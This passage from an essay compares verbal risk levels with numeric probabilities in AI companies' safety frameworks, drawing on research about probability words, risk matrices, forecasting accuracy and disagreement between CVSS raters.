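Companies have reasons to describe risks mildly, including to avoid alarming customers and investors. A reader who suspects this may treat "low" as "medium", while a more trusting reader takes the word at face value. The two could then disagree about the level of risk even though both read the company's verdict correctly. A company that used "low" honestly could not stop the suspicious reader from adjusting it upward.

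The problem persists with numbers. Sirota and Juanchich (2012) subtitled their study of politeness *Even numerical probabilities are under their spell!* A listener can suspect that a speaker said "10%" to soften an estimate of 20%. But a number at least gives the listener a specific claim to doubt, and outsiders can ask the company how it arrived at that number.

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1993) found that most people preferred to express their own uncertainty in words, which they found easier and more natural, but to receive other people's in numbers, because they wanted precision. Safety frameworks favor words, as one would expect when the people describing the risk choose the format.

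### Risks below 1%

Most of this research uses probabilities between about 5% and 95%, but the relevant figures for AI may be much smaller. *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 comparison of government guidance with company policies, discusses risk tolerances from 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year down to 1 in 10 billion (0.00000001%). The highest is a million times the lowest, yet all of them would fall under the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" and below the lowest band on the American intelligence scale.

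Medicine offers better evidence about small risks. European guidelines for medicine leaflets are among the few official sources that define words for probabilities as low as those in the AI debate. In these guidelines, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, a "rare" one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a "very rare" one fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) tested two of them in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*. The participants were 120 hospital outpatients who took statins, which lower cholesterol. Each read about one side effect, either constipation or pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. Some saw a word for how often the side effect occurs, and others saw a percentage.

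| Side effect | Stated risk | Average estimate after the word | Average estimate after the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "Common", or 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | "Rare", or 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "rare" overestimated the risk by a factor of 450, on average, while those who read the percentage overestimated it by a factor of about 50. The error was larger for the smaller risk in both formats.

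Part of the error may come from how people answer such questions. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can't give an answer between 0% and 1%, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. Patients may also have thought they were more vulnerable than other people. But these explanations apply to both formats, and the gap between the formats was large.

If this result also held for AI, a company that privately estimated a risk at 0.04% and described it as "very low" would lead some readers to think the risk was several per cent. That would alarm the public more than the company intended. Readers of a technical report may be more used to small probabilities than patients in a clinic are, but they still couldn't work out the company's estimate from the words "very low" alone.

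Readers can also make the opposite error. In *Improbable outcomes: Infrequent or extraordinary?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Riege (2013) showed people the range of observed results for something, such as how long a computer battery lasted, and asked them to name an "improbable" outcome. Many named a value outside the range, which had never occurred. Someone who uses the word this way may take "very unlikely" to mean that a catastrophe won't happen. The official scales allow the phrase to describe a 5% chance, which would badly mislead this reader.

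### "High" and "Critical"

These findings apply more directly to phrases such as "very unlikely" than to "low" risk. When Anthropic calls expected harm "low", it is describing severity as well as probability, so two readers could agree on the expected harm but imagine very different disasters and want different safeguards.

OpenAI's "Critical" is a capability label and doesn't express a likelihood, so no percentage is the correct reading of it. Differences in how people translate "unlikely" are therefore weak evidence of how well they understand "Critical". The research on tables is more relevant, because OpenAI also defines its labels in a separate document. Someone who reads in the news that a model is "Critical" is in much the same position as a participant who had to click to see the scale. Many readers will probably go by the everyday meaning of the word, and when they learn that the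 company released the model anyway, some may decide that the label means very little.

Skiers and climbers use a closer equivalent, the North American avalanche danger scale, which has five levels from Low to Extreme. In *The user perspective on the avalanche danger scale*, Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023) analysed 3,195 survey responses from people who used the scale to plan their own trips. The danger rises more steeply with each level, but the most common view among respondents was that it rose in equal steps.

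Readers could make the same mistake with High and Critical. The words sound close in severity, but OpenAI reserves Critical for qualitatively new routes to severe harm, and the label doesn't show how large the difference is. OpenAI could explain the difference in the announcement itself, for example by saying what the Critical model can do that the High model could not. Like the brackets in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, this would clarify the label, but it wouldn't require a probability.

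Research on likelihood words is a better guide to the vague terms inside the definitions, such as "significantly" and "meaningful", because in both cases people have to decide where a boundary falls on a continuous quantity. The findings on severity, direction and tact are harder to apply. For example, severity is already part of what "Critical" means, so a reader who finds the word frightening hasn't necessarily misread it.

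### People misread numbers too

Defenders of labels can point to a lot of evidence that people struggle with probabilities in any form. *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale among Highly Educated Samples* (Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer, 2001) found that 16% to 20% of participants got the simplest questions wrong, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 of every 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high.

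People can also disagree about what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard answer, that it rains on 30% of the days with such a forecast. Others thought it would rain 30% of the time or over 30% of the area.

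An AI company could cause the same confusion by reporting "0.1%" without saying what it measures. The figure could be the chance per model or per year, and the event could be an attempted attack or a thousand deaths. Anthropic also distinguishes the risk that its own systems add from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Both "0.1%" and "low" need this information. Without it, the number could mislead readers more because it looks complete, but they are less likely to notice that the information is missing when they read "low".

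The objection is stronger for very small numbers. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) described a chemical plant to different groups, changing only the yearly chance of a deadly accident, which was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups judged the danger to be similar, even though the largest risk was 100 times the smallest. People became more sensitive to the figures when they could compare them with detailed descriptions of more familiar risks, such as car accidents.

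If a company replaced "very low" with "1 in a million", most readers would not feel how that differs from 1 in 100,000. A regulator could still compare the figure with a limit, and a researcher could add it to other estimates. For everyone else, the company would do better to state the event and the period the figure covers, and compare it with a familiar risk.

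## Do a few levels lead to worse decisions than numbers?

A regulator who knew exactly what a company meant by "low" would still learn only that the risk lay somewhere in a range, even if the company's assessors knew more. That may not matter if the assessors can't tell one risk in the range from another, or if knowing more wouldn't change anyone's decision.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

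An expert who can't tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance loses nothing by calling both "likely". Rounding might even help, because people are often overconfident and rounding can move their most extreme estimates towards the middle.

Researchers can test this by scoring forecasts before and after rounding them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria by the end of 2018. If Assad had fallen, the forecast would have scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. He stayed in power, so it would score (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

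A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a sound 60% forecast will look wrong four times in ten. Over hundreds of questions, luck mostly evens out, and the forecasters with the lowest average scores are those who give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used this method in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* on 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters were volunteers who gave numeric probabilities on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the level it fell into. With three equal levels, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

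The study used levels that match how intelligence analysts write. When analysts write "we assess", they convey only that a statement is probably true, which amounts to two levels. Low, moderate and high confidence make three. Two official American scales of probability words have seven levels each, one with equal steps and a newer one with narrower steps at the ends. The table shows how much rounding to these levels increased the Brier score on average.

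| Forecasters | Seven levels, narrower at the ends | Seven equal levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Most forecasters lost very little accuracy with seven levels and much more with two or three. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy on every scale. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that "it is the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters whose beliefs are being discarded".

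The superforecasters' percentage losses look so large partly because their scores were very good to begin with, so a small absolute loss is a large proportional one. A few questions also raised the averages. Their median loss was 55% with three levels and 10% with seven equal levels, still far more than for anyone else.

### Why skill matters most for rare events

A hypothetical example shows why rounding to levels hurts good forecasters more. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 2% chance and two happen, the average Brier score is about 0.020 (lower is better). On a three-level scale, each forecast becomes 16.7% and the average score doubles to 0.041. If an overconfident forecaster also says 2% each time but 15 of the events happen, rounding improves the score from 0.144 to 0.128, because 16.7% happens to be closer to the actual rate of 15%.

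Similarly, in the tournament data, when superforecasters gave an event less than about a 14% chance, rounding to seven equal levels worsened their scores by 86% on average, with a median of 32%. Across all forecasters, rounding in this range worsened scores by only 3.4% on average, and the median score improved slightly. The case for precise numbers is therefore strongest when very good assessors are judging rare events, but it is weak when the assessors are ordinary.

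This matters for AI because companies hope that the catastrophes they worry about are far less likely than 14%. Nobody has shown that AI risk assessors have the superforecasters' skill, but they may be able to acquire some of it. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many levels each person could use before finer distinctions stopped improving accuracy. The average superforecaster could use about 11. People with an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could use more levels than others. Education and mathematical ability made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

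Forecasting in the tournament was easier in several ways than forecasting an AI catastrophe. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, got a definite answer to every question, and could learn from their scores. A company that estimates the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic has none of these advantages.

Friedman and colleagues also rounded numbers that people had already given, so they did not test how the same people would have answered on a verbal scale. The study's levels are levels of probability, so the results apply only loosely to a capability label such as OpenAI's "High".

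A loss of accuracy does not always lead to a worse decision. The Brier score barely changes when a tiny probability is wrong, however important the error is. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.05% and a coarse scale turns it into 0.5%, the expected Brier score rises by only about 0.00002. But the estimate of expected deaths is ten times too high, and a company that delays releases at any risk above 0.2% would wrongly delay this one. Rounding a 60% forecast to 65% worsens the score about 120 times as much but would change few decisions.

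### How a risk matrix can reverse two risks

Many organisations combine two sets of levels in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell is coloured, usually green, yellow or red, to show the overall risk. The British government publishes a matrix in its National Risk Register, and the World Health Organization recommends them for outbreaks and drinking water. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't use a matrix to set their capability thresholds, but the European Code accepts one as a way to report AI risk.

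*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs get the same colour even though one risk is far larger, and in other pairs the smaller risk gets the worse colour.

The simplest matrix has two levels, low and high, for both probability and severity. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst possible harm, and the company divides low from high at 0.5.

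| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability above 0.5** | Yellow | Red |
| **Probability below 0.5** | Green | Yellow |

A hazard with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 is green, and its expected loss is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. A hazard with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.05 is yellow, but its expected loss is 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275. The green hazard's expected loss is about seven times as large, so a manager who started with the worst colours would deal with the smaller risk first.

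Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Suppose every hazard a company faces lies on a line where probability equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 then has a probability of 0.15 and an expected loss of 0.09, and the matrix rates it yellow. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a probability of 0.35 and an expected loss of 0.14, but the matrix rates it green. All the yellow hazards on this line have an expected loss below 0.125, and all the green ones have at least that much. Someone who relied on the colours to choose the larger of a yellow and a green risk would therefore always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

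In practice, worse hazards are often rarer, although they don't fall on such a neat line. This is partly because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. The pattern probably holds for AI too, since chatbots give bad advice every day, while a model helping to start an epidemic would be rare.

### Why better colours can't remove the problem

A company cannot avoid reversals by adding cells or choosing the colours more carefully. Hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe event must be less likely to carry the same risk. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so these curves always cut across them. As a result, when two neighbouring cells have different ratings, some hazards in the higher-rated cell have a lower expected loss than some in the other.

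Cox worked out what a matrix could still achieve. For a reader without the original paper, the argument is set out in Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). Cox began with three modest requirements:

- Every red hazard must have a larger expected loss than every green one.
- A small increase in probability and severity must not take a hazard straight from green to red.
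- As far as the grid allows, hazards with equal expected losses should not get different colours. Cox applied this strictly only to red and green.

Under these rules, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one, so the matrix needs at least three colours. The only valid colouring of a three-by-three grid has green in the bottom row and left column, red in the top right corner, and yellow in the other three cells. A four-by-four grid with three colours also has only one valid colouring.

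This matters for catastrophic risks because the whole lowest-probability row is green, including the cell for the most severe events. If the company has divided both scales into equal thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green, with an expected loss of 0.30. A hazard with a probability and severity of 0.35 is yellow, with an expected loss of about 0.12. The matrix ranks these two in the wrong order even though it meets all of Cox's requirements, because none of them requires every yellow hazard to have a higher expected loss than every green one.

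Engineers writing in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, found that most of the papers they examined coloured their risk matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells carried less risk than yellow ones.

Cox also objects that a colour doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce a risk, or by how much the spending would reduce it. Suppose a red risk has an expected loss of $10 million a year and a yellow one $4 million. If $1 million would cut the red risk by a tenth or the yellow risk by half, the company should spend it on the yellow one, because that would reduce the expected loss by $2 million a year instead of $1 million. Numeric estimates of the two risks wouldn't be enough to reach this answer either, but the company could combine them with figures for each safeguard's cost and effect, which it can't do with colours.

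### What people have done to improve matrices

As a remedy, the risk analyst Levine proposed in 2012 that each level of probability and severity be a fixed multiple of the one below, instead of a fixed amount higher. If each level is ten times the one below, a cell for events with a 1–10% chance and 100–1,000 deaths covers expected losses of 1 to 100 deaths. The next cell up in severity covers 10 to 1,000. A hazard in the higher cell can still have a smaller expected loss than one in the lower cell, but by no more than a factor of ten. The grid with equal steps has no such limit, because a yellow hazard can have a severity close to zero.

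*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) applied a matrix of this kind to 12 infections that Canadian patients might catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which Cox had warned about. For example, HIV was very severe but appeared in about one donor in a million, while most donors carried the far milder Epstein-Barr virus.

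The matrix did better than one might expect from Cox's theory. All the real infections in the yellow cells had larger calculated risks than those in the green cells. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by adding four invented infections that fitted the general trend. Two of these were rated yellow although their risks were well below that of a common virus rated green. But even without the invented infections, the largest risk in the green cells was about 1,000 times the smallest.

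This is only partly reassuring. None of the real infections belonged in the two highest risk categories, so the study couldn't show whether the matrix would rank such infections correctly. The researchers also assigned the severity scores using their own judgment, on a scale from 10 to 100,000. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to start a discussion but shouldn't base the decision on the colour alone.

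They also describe a better procedure from Alberta, where managers of water supplies give each hazard numeric scores for likelihood and consequence, then multiply them. The product determines where the hazard goes in the matrix, so the matrix displays the numbers instead of replacing them. This procedure probably avoids the worst reversals if the scores are sensible.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments that tested what 2,699 members of the British public understood when they looked at a matrix. Participants compared imaginary flood risks on scales where each level was about five times the one below. For instance, they had to work out which of two measures had reduced a risk more.

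In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 questions correctly, compared with 7.2 for people who read a short paragraph. That difference could have been due to chance. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right scored slightly higher, at 7.75.

The second experiment improved scores in a much simpler way, by changing the labels on the levels. Some participants saw levels labelled 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone had read that each level was five times the last. Scores averaged 7.6 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second. Some of the highest scores came from people who saw the second set in a text with no grid, so most of the benefit came from the labels rather than the grid.

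AI companies could easily copy this, for example by labeling their levels 1, 10 and 100 to show readers how much worse the top level is than the middle one. But people still got more than 40% of the questions wrong with the better labels, and the labels would mislead readers if the company didn't know the real ratio between its levels.

Colour can also distort which risks people choose to reduce. Researchers at the Winton Centre in Cambridge, which studies how to communicate risk, found that people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are the most likely to use risk matrices at work, were the most likely to show this bias. Suppose a safety team can cut one risk from 1.1% to 0.9%, which takes it from yellow to green, or cut an equally severe risk from 8% to 4%, which leaves it red. The second choice removes 20 times as much risk, but the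 bias would favour the first because it changes the colour. The Winton Centre advises against using colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

### When people choose with words or numbers

All of this concerns the information that reaches decision-makers, and doesn't show that they would use better information if they had it. In 1961, President Kennedy's military advisers privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. They wrote to him that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. Friedman and colleagues tell this story as a warning against vague language, and the officer who wrote the report came to regret leaving out the figure. But nobody knows whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%".

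Psychologists have compared words and numbers in experiments with small bets and found little difference. In 1988, Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten asked people to value gambles whose chance of winning was shown as a number, a shaded area on a spinner or a phrase that the participant had earlier picked for that same chance. People valued the gambles similarly in all three cases, with a slight advantage for numbers. Because the participants had picked the phrases themselves, they could hardly misunderstand them, so the experiment mostly measured the effect of vagueness. In 1990, Erev and Cohen had basketball experts describe the chances of events in upcoming games, and students used the descriptions to value bets. The students did about as well with words as with numbers.

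Words may make some choices more consistent. People often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992), in *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, asked 60 people to choose between such bets and to price them, using estimates from six analysts. Participants made this reversal significantly less often when the estimates were in words rather than numbers.

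Consistent decisions can still be bad. Someone who always chose the larger prize, whatever the odds, would be perfectly consistent and would lose money. Still, these experiments are evidence against the assumption that numbers always improve decisions. They are less helpful for judging rules on AI, because the participants were choosing between modest bets at moderate odds. A phrase that works for a 30% chance may not help someone choose between chances of 0.1% and 0.001%.

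### What national security officials did with numbers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, studied decisions closer to those an AI company faces. They tested two common objections to numbers. One is that a figure makes a guess look scientific and so encourages people to take risks. The other is that experts who aren't used to numbers will make worse estimates with them. The participants were 407 officials, most of them senior American military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public recruited online.

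In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed action, such as a raid to free three hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if they were, soldiers would "very likely" get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead of those words. Everyone then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting to gather more information, on a seven-point scale.

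Numbers made some groups more cautious. Among the 199 officials who read only about the hostages, average support for the raid fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. Among the public, support also fell by about half a point across all the scenarios. But among the other 208 officials, who read three different scenarios, support fell by only 0.1 overall, which could easily have been chance. There is therefore good evidence that numbers don't make officials more willing to take risks, but the evidence on whether numbers make them more cautious is mixed.

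One possible reason for the caution is that people can multiply numbers. With a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is 52% (0.65 × 0.8). "Likely" followed by "very likely" sounds better than that. Readers may also have taken "very likely" to mean more than 80%, in which case the words changed their estimate as well as their reaction to it.

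More caution isn't always better, since delaying a rescue can also lead to deaths. But in AI, critics of numeric estimates often worry that a figure will give executives false confidence to go ahead. This experiment is some evidence against that, at least when people receive the estimate from someone else.

In the second experiment, people who used numbers did worse than people who used words. Officials and members of the public estimated how likely each of 35 statements about world affairs was to be true. One statement was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some people answered with percentages and some with a seven-word scale. To compare the two fairly, the researchers converted all the answers to the same seven values. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. For the public, the difference was 11%.

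The main cause was overconfidence. The officials' numeric estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for their verbal ones. A person who feels nearly sure may start at 100% and come down to 95%, while someone using the verbal scale may choose "very likely", which covers a wider range. The gap shrank to 4–8% when the researchers converted the words to numbers in other ways, so some of it may have come from how people understood the scale.

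Using numbers lowered scores mainly among the worst assessors. Among officials and members of the public with better than average scores, those who used numbers did about as well as those who used words. This helps to explain why the tournament study found the opposite result. The tournament's forecasters had chosen to practise with numbers for months, and many had received training, whereas the officials did the task once, in a survey.

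Training might reduce the overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. An AI company could act on both sets of findings by training the people who make its estimates, checking their accuracy on questions with known answers, and only then sending their numbers to its executives. If it only replaced a form that asked for "low, medium or high" with one that asked for a percentage, its estimates might well get worse.

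The direction of the error would also matter. An overconfident assessor who thinks a catastrophe is improbable will tend to write 0.1% where 1% would be more accurate. The executives would then see a precise figure that was ten times too low, and the caution that numbers seem to encourage might not make up for the error.

### A scale with little connection to action

The US Department of Homeland Security used a colour-coded terrorism alert until 2011. Its five levels ran from green for a low risk of attack to red for a severe one, but none was tied to a clear response. The government also never attached probabilities to the levels, so nobody outside government could check whether an orange alert had been justified.

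Federal agencies had to prepare protective measures for each colour, but for states, companies and ordinary people the measures were voluntary or very general. The national level never dropped to green or blue, the two lowest colours. When it rose from yellow to orange, a family could do little except be more watchful, and had no way to tell how much more. When the department announced the end of the system, it acknowledged that the colours had often given people little practical information.

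The alerts that replaced it also used labels such as "elevated" and "imminent", which, as Friedman and colleagues note, have no clear probabilities either. But the department promised to describe the threat, recommend steps to take and give each alert an end date. This linked the alerts to action, a sensible priority for a public warning because most people need to know what to do more than they need to know the odds.

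OpenAI's Critical level is tied much more closely to action, at least inside the company, where it led to stricter security and monitoring. For people outside, it is more like the old alert. If a hospital or bank reads that a new model is Critical in cybersecurity, it learns that it should probably be more careful, but not how much to spend or what to do first.

### When a few levels are enough

A company deciding whether to take a single action needs to know only whether the risk is above the point where the action becomes worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a harm that would cost $1 billion. The safeguard is worth buying, by the cost-loss rule, when the chance of harm is above 1%. A two-level scale with its boundary at 1% would always lead to the same decision as an exact probability.

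Mistakes close to the scale's boundary would also cost little. If the true risk is 1.1% and an assessor wrongly puts the model in the lower level, the company saves $10 million and accepts an expected loss of $11 million, so the error costs it $1 million. If the true risk is 20%, the same error costs $190 million, but assessors are much less likely to make it. A rough estimate is therefore usually good enough when most risks are far from the boundary.

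The costs rise when the boundary is in the wrong place. If the company drew it at 5%, a model with a 4% risk would go without the safeguard even if the assessors were perfect, and the company would lose an expected $30 million by leaving it out.

Even a well-placed boundary between levels suits only one decision, because the right cutoff depends on the downsides of acting. It also suits only some readers, since a bank and a school considering the same model stand to lose different amounts.

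For most assessors, using seven levels instead of two recovers nearly all of the accuracy lost to rounding, at least for the moderate probabilities in the forecasting tournament. Rare catastrophes need a different scale, on which each level covers probabilities several times higher than the level below. Seven equally wide levels would put a 1 in 10 risk and a 1 in 10 million risk in the same level, while seven levels with tenfold steps would separate them.

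A few levels therefore suit the early part of a safety framework best. When a company first suspects that a model could help attackers, it usually has one obvious response, which is to tighten security. A release decision involves more options. OpenAI could have kept Astra back for another month, offered it only to vetted customers, weakened its cyber abilities or released it with more monitoring. These options have different drawbacks and remove different shares of the risk, but the label "Critical" doesn't distinguish between them.

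## Do assessors agree more on a level or on a number?

Someone has to judge a model "Critical" before that level can trigger anything, and two competent assessors may judge differently. Assessors who can't agree on a probability could plausibly still agree on a level, because a broad category leaves room for small differences of opinion. But when a small difference crosses the boundary between two levels, the assessors disagree about what the company must do.

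### Disagreement near a threshold

A simple model shows how much disagreement depends on the distance from a threshold. Two assessors each measure an AI system's capability with some error and say "above" if their result exceeds the threshold. Their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a typical size called the standard error. If each assessor has a chance p of saying "above", the chance that the first says "above" and the second says "below" is p × (1 − p). The opposite split is equally likely, so the chance that they disagree is 2p(1 − p).

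| True capability | Chance that one assessor says "above" | Chance that two assessors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| One standard error above | 84% | 27% |
| Two standard errors above | 98% | 4% |
| Three standard errors above | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The chance of disagreement is the same at equal distances below the threshold. At the threshold, two assessors agree no more than half the time, as they would by chance.

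A high overall agreement rate can therefore hide agreement no better than chance on the hard cases. If 90 systems out of 100 are three standard errors from the threshold and ten are exactly on it, the assessors will agree on about 95 of the 100 while disagreeing on half of those ten. A company needs assessors for the hard cases, because it can tell without a panel that a small, old chatbot can't break into a hardened operating system.

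Averaging the results of more assessors usually makes agreement on a level more likely. If four people measure independently and average their results, the standard error halves, so a system that was one standard error from the threshold is now two away. The chance of disagreement falls from 27% between two single assessors to 4% between two panels of four. For a system exactly on the threshold, it stays at 50% however large the panels are.

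The model also assumes that assessors' errors are independent, but colleagues at one company usually read the same test results. They will therefore agree more often than the table suggests, including on wrong answers. Assessors with different evidence are more likely to disagree. For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, but Irregular's separate tests could have supported a rating of High.

Assessors who give probabilities can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If a company releases a model only when the risk is below 1%, an assessor who says 0.9% and another who says 1.1% disagree about the release just as much as two who say "High" and "Critical". But the probabilities show how close the two assessors are, so the company can look for the small assumption that divides them or treat the case as too close to call. If it saw only "below" and "above", it couldn't tell this pair from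 one whose estimates were 0.01% and 50%.

### Correcting for chance

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would match if they assigned labels at random, with each assessor using each label as often as they do now. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

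Suppose two assessors rate the same 100 systems and each say "above" for five of them, but never for the same ones. They agree on the other 90, so their agreement rate is 90%. By chance they would have agreed on (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95) = 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A company could truthfully report 90% agreement even though the assessors never agreed that any system was dangerous.

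Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common each label is. If two assessors differ on four systems in 100, kappa is 0.92 when each puts half the systems above the threshold, but only 0.58 when each puts five above it. Comparing kappas from studies with different mixes of cases is therefore risky. For ordered levels, many researchers use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two assessors choose neighbouring levels.

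Every version of kappa compares only the labels, so it misses disagreement within a level. If "low" covers everything below 10%, an assessor who estimates 1% and one who estimates 9% will both choose "low", although one thinks the harm is nine times as likely as the other does. Experts' estimates for AI catastrophe often differ by far more than a factor of nine, so choosing the same label is weak evidence that assessors agree on the probability.

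### How consistently experts rate software flaws

Cybersecurity has a close counterpart to AI companies' labels in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which sorts software flaws into Low, Medium, High and Critical. In version 3.1, evaluators answer eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 that determines the level. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical.

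An assessor's answer to one question can decide the level. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take over a program scores 9.8 (Critical) if the victim doesn't have to do anything, but 8.8 (High) if the victim has to click on a link.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each rate four of eight flaws, all of common types. When rating a malicious script stored on a website, 58% said the victim has to do something for the attack to work and 42% said the victim does not. Two participants picked at random would disagree on this 49% of the time, almost as often as in the boundary model's worst case. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, for all five flaws where the researchers examined this question.

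The researchers deliberately chose questions that experienced evaluators found troublesome, so the results don't show how often people disagree about an average flaw. They are better evidence about cases near a boundary, which included well-known problems such as the three most dangerous types of software weakness on a widely used 2022 list.

Participants with more years of CVSS experience (the average was 6.5) were no better at matching the official guidance. Participants who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% had never read it. Part of the problem was therefore that some people didn't know the existing rules, which a company could fix more easily than an ambiguous definition.

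Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. About 43% of all the repeated ratings were at a different level. Differences in expertise or employer between assessors can't explain these changes, because each person's ratings were compared only with their own earlier ones. Adding a second assessor will not produce a stable rating if people can't reproduce their own.

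Professional organisations also disagree in their everyday work. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared how the US National Vulnerability Database and the companies and other bodies that register flaws had scored the same 44,180 flaws. For 73% of the registering bodies, the median flaw had at least one answer that differed from the database's. In a statistical analysis of nearly all these flaws, the final scores differed in about 61% of cases.

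Some of these disagreements were legitimate. A Linux distributor may rate a flaw as less severe because its own version switches on a protection that others leave off. Software makers also know things about their products that the database's analysts can't see. But organisations were also inconsistent with themselves. In 47% of the groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type and product, Microsoft had given different answers. The flaws may have differed in ways the descriptions left out, but readers couldn't tell whether they did.

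Analysts who had carried out an attack sometimes rated it differently from those who had not. One flaw let an attacker break out of a container, a sealed-off environment for running software. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had carried out this attack to rate it. The analysts concluded that the attacker needed high-level privileges, an answer that none of the four organisations in the comparison had given. Assessors who agree after reading the same report may all have missed something they would have noticed by trying the attack.

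Consistency seems to have improved since the start of 2025. The share of registering bodies whose score for a typical flaw differed from the database's fell from 48% to 16% on a more lenient measure, which counts a flaw as agreed when the database gives no score of its own. Part of the fall could therefore come from the database scoring fewer flaws. But several organisations had named thin descriptions as a cause of disagreement, and the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer also dropped, from over 20% to 2.4%.

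CVSS results apply to numbers as well as levels, because evaluators' answers produce a score first and then a label. A score of 8.8 looks precise but is no more reliable than the answers behind it. CVSS scores measure severity, though, not the probability of an attack. Another system, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted both sets of scores into ten bands and found a kappa of 0.00 between the two systems. They could both still be right, since a severe flaw may attract no attackers.

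### Why the middle categories fare worst

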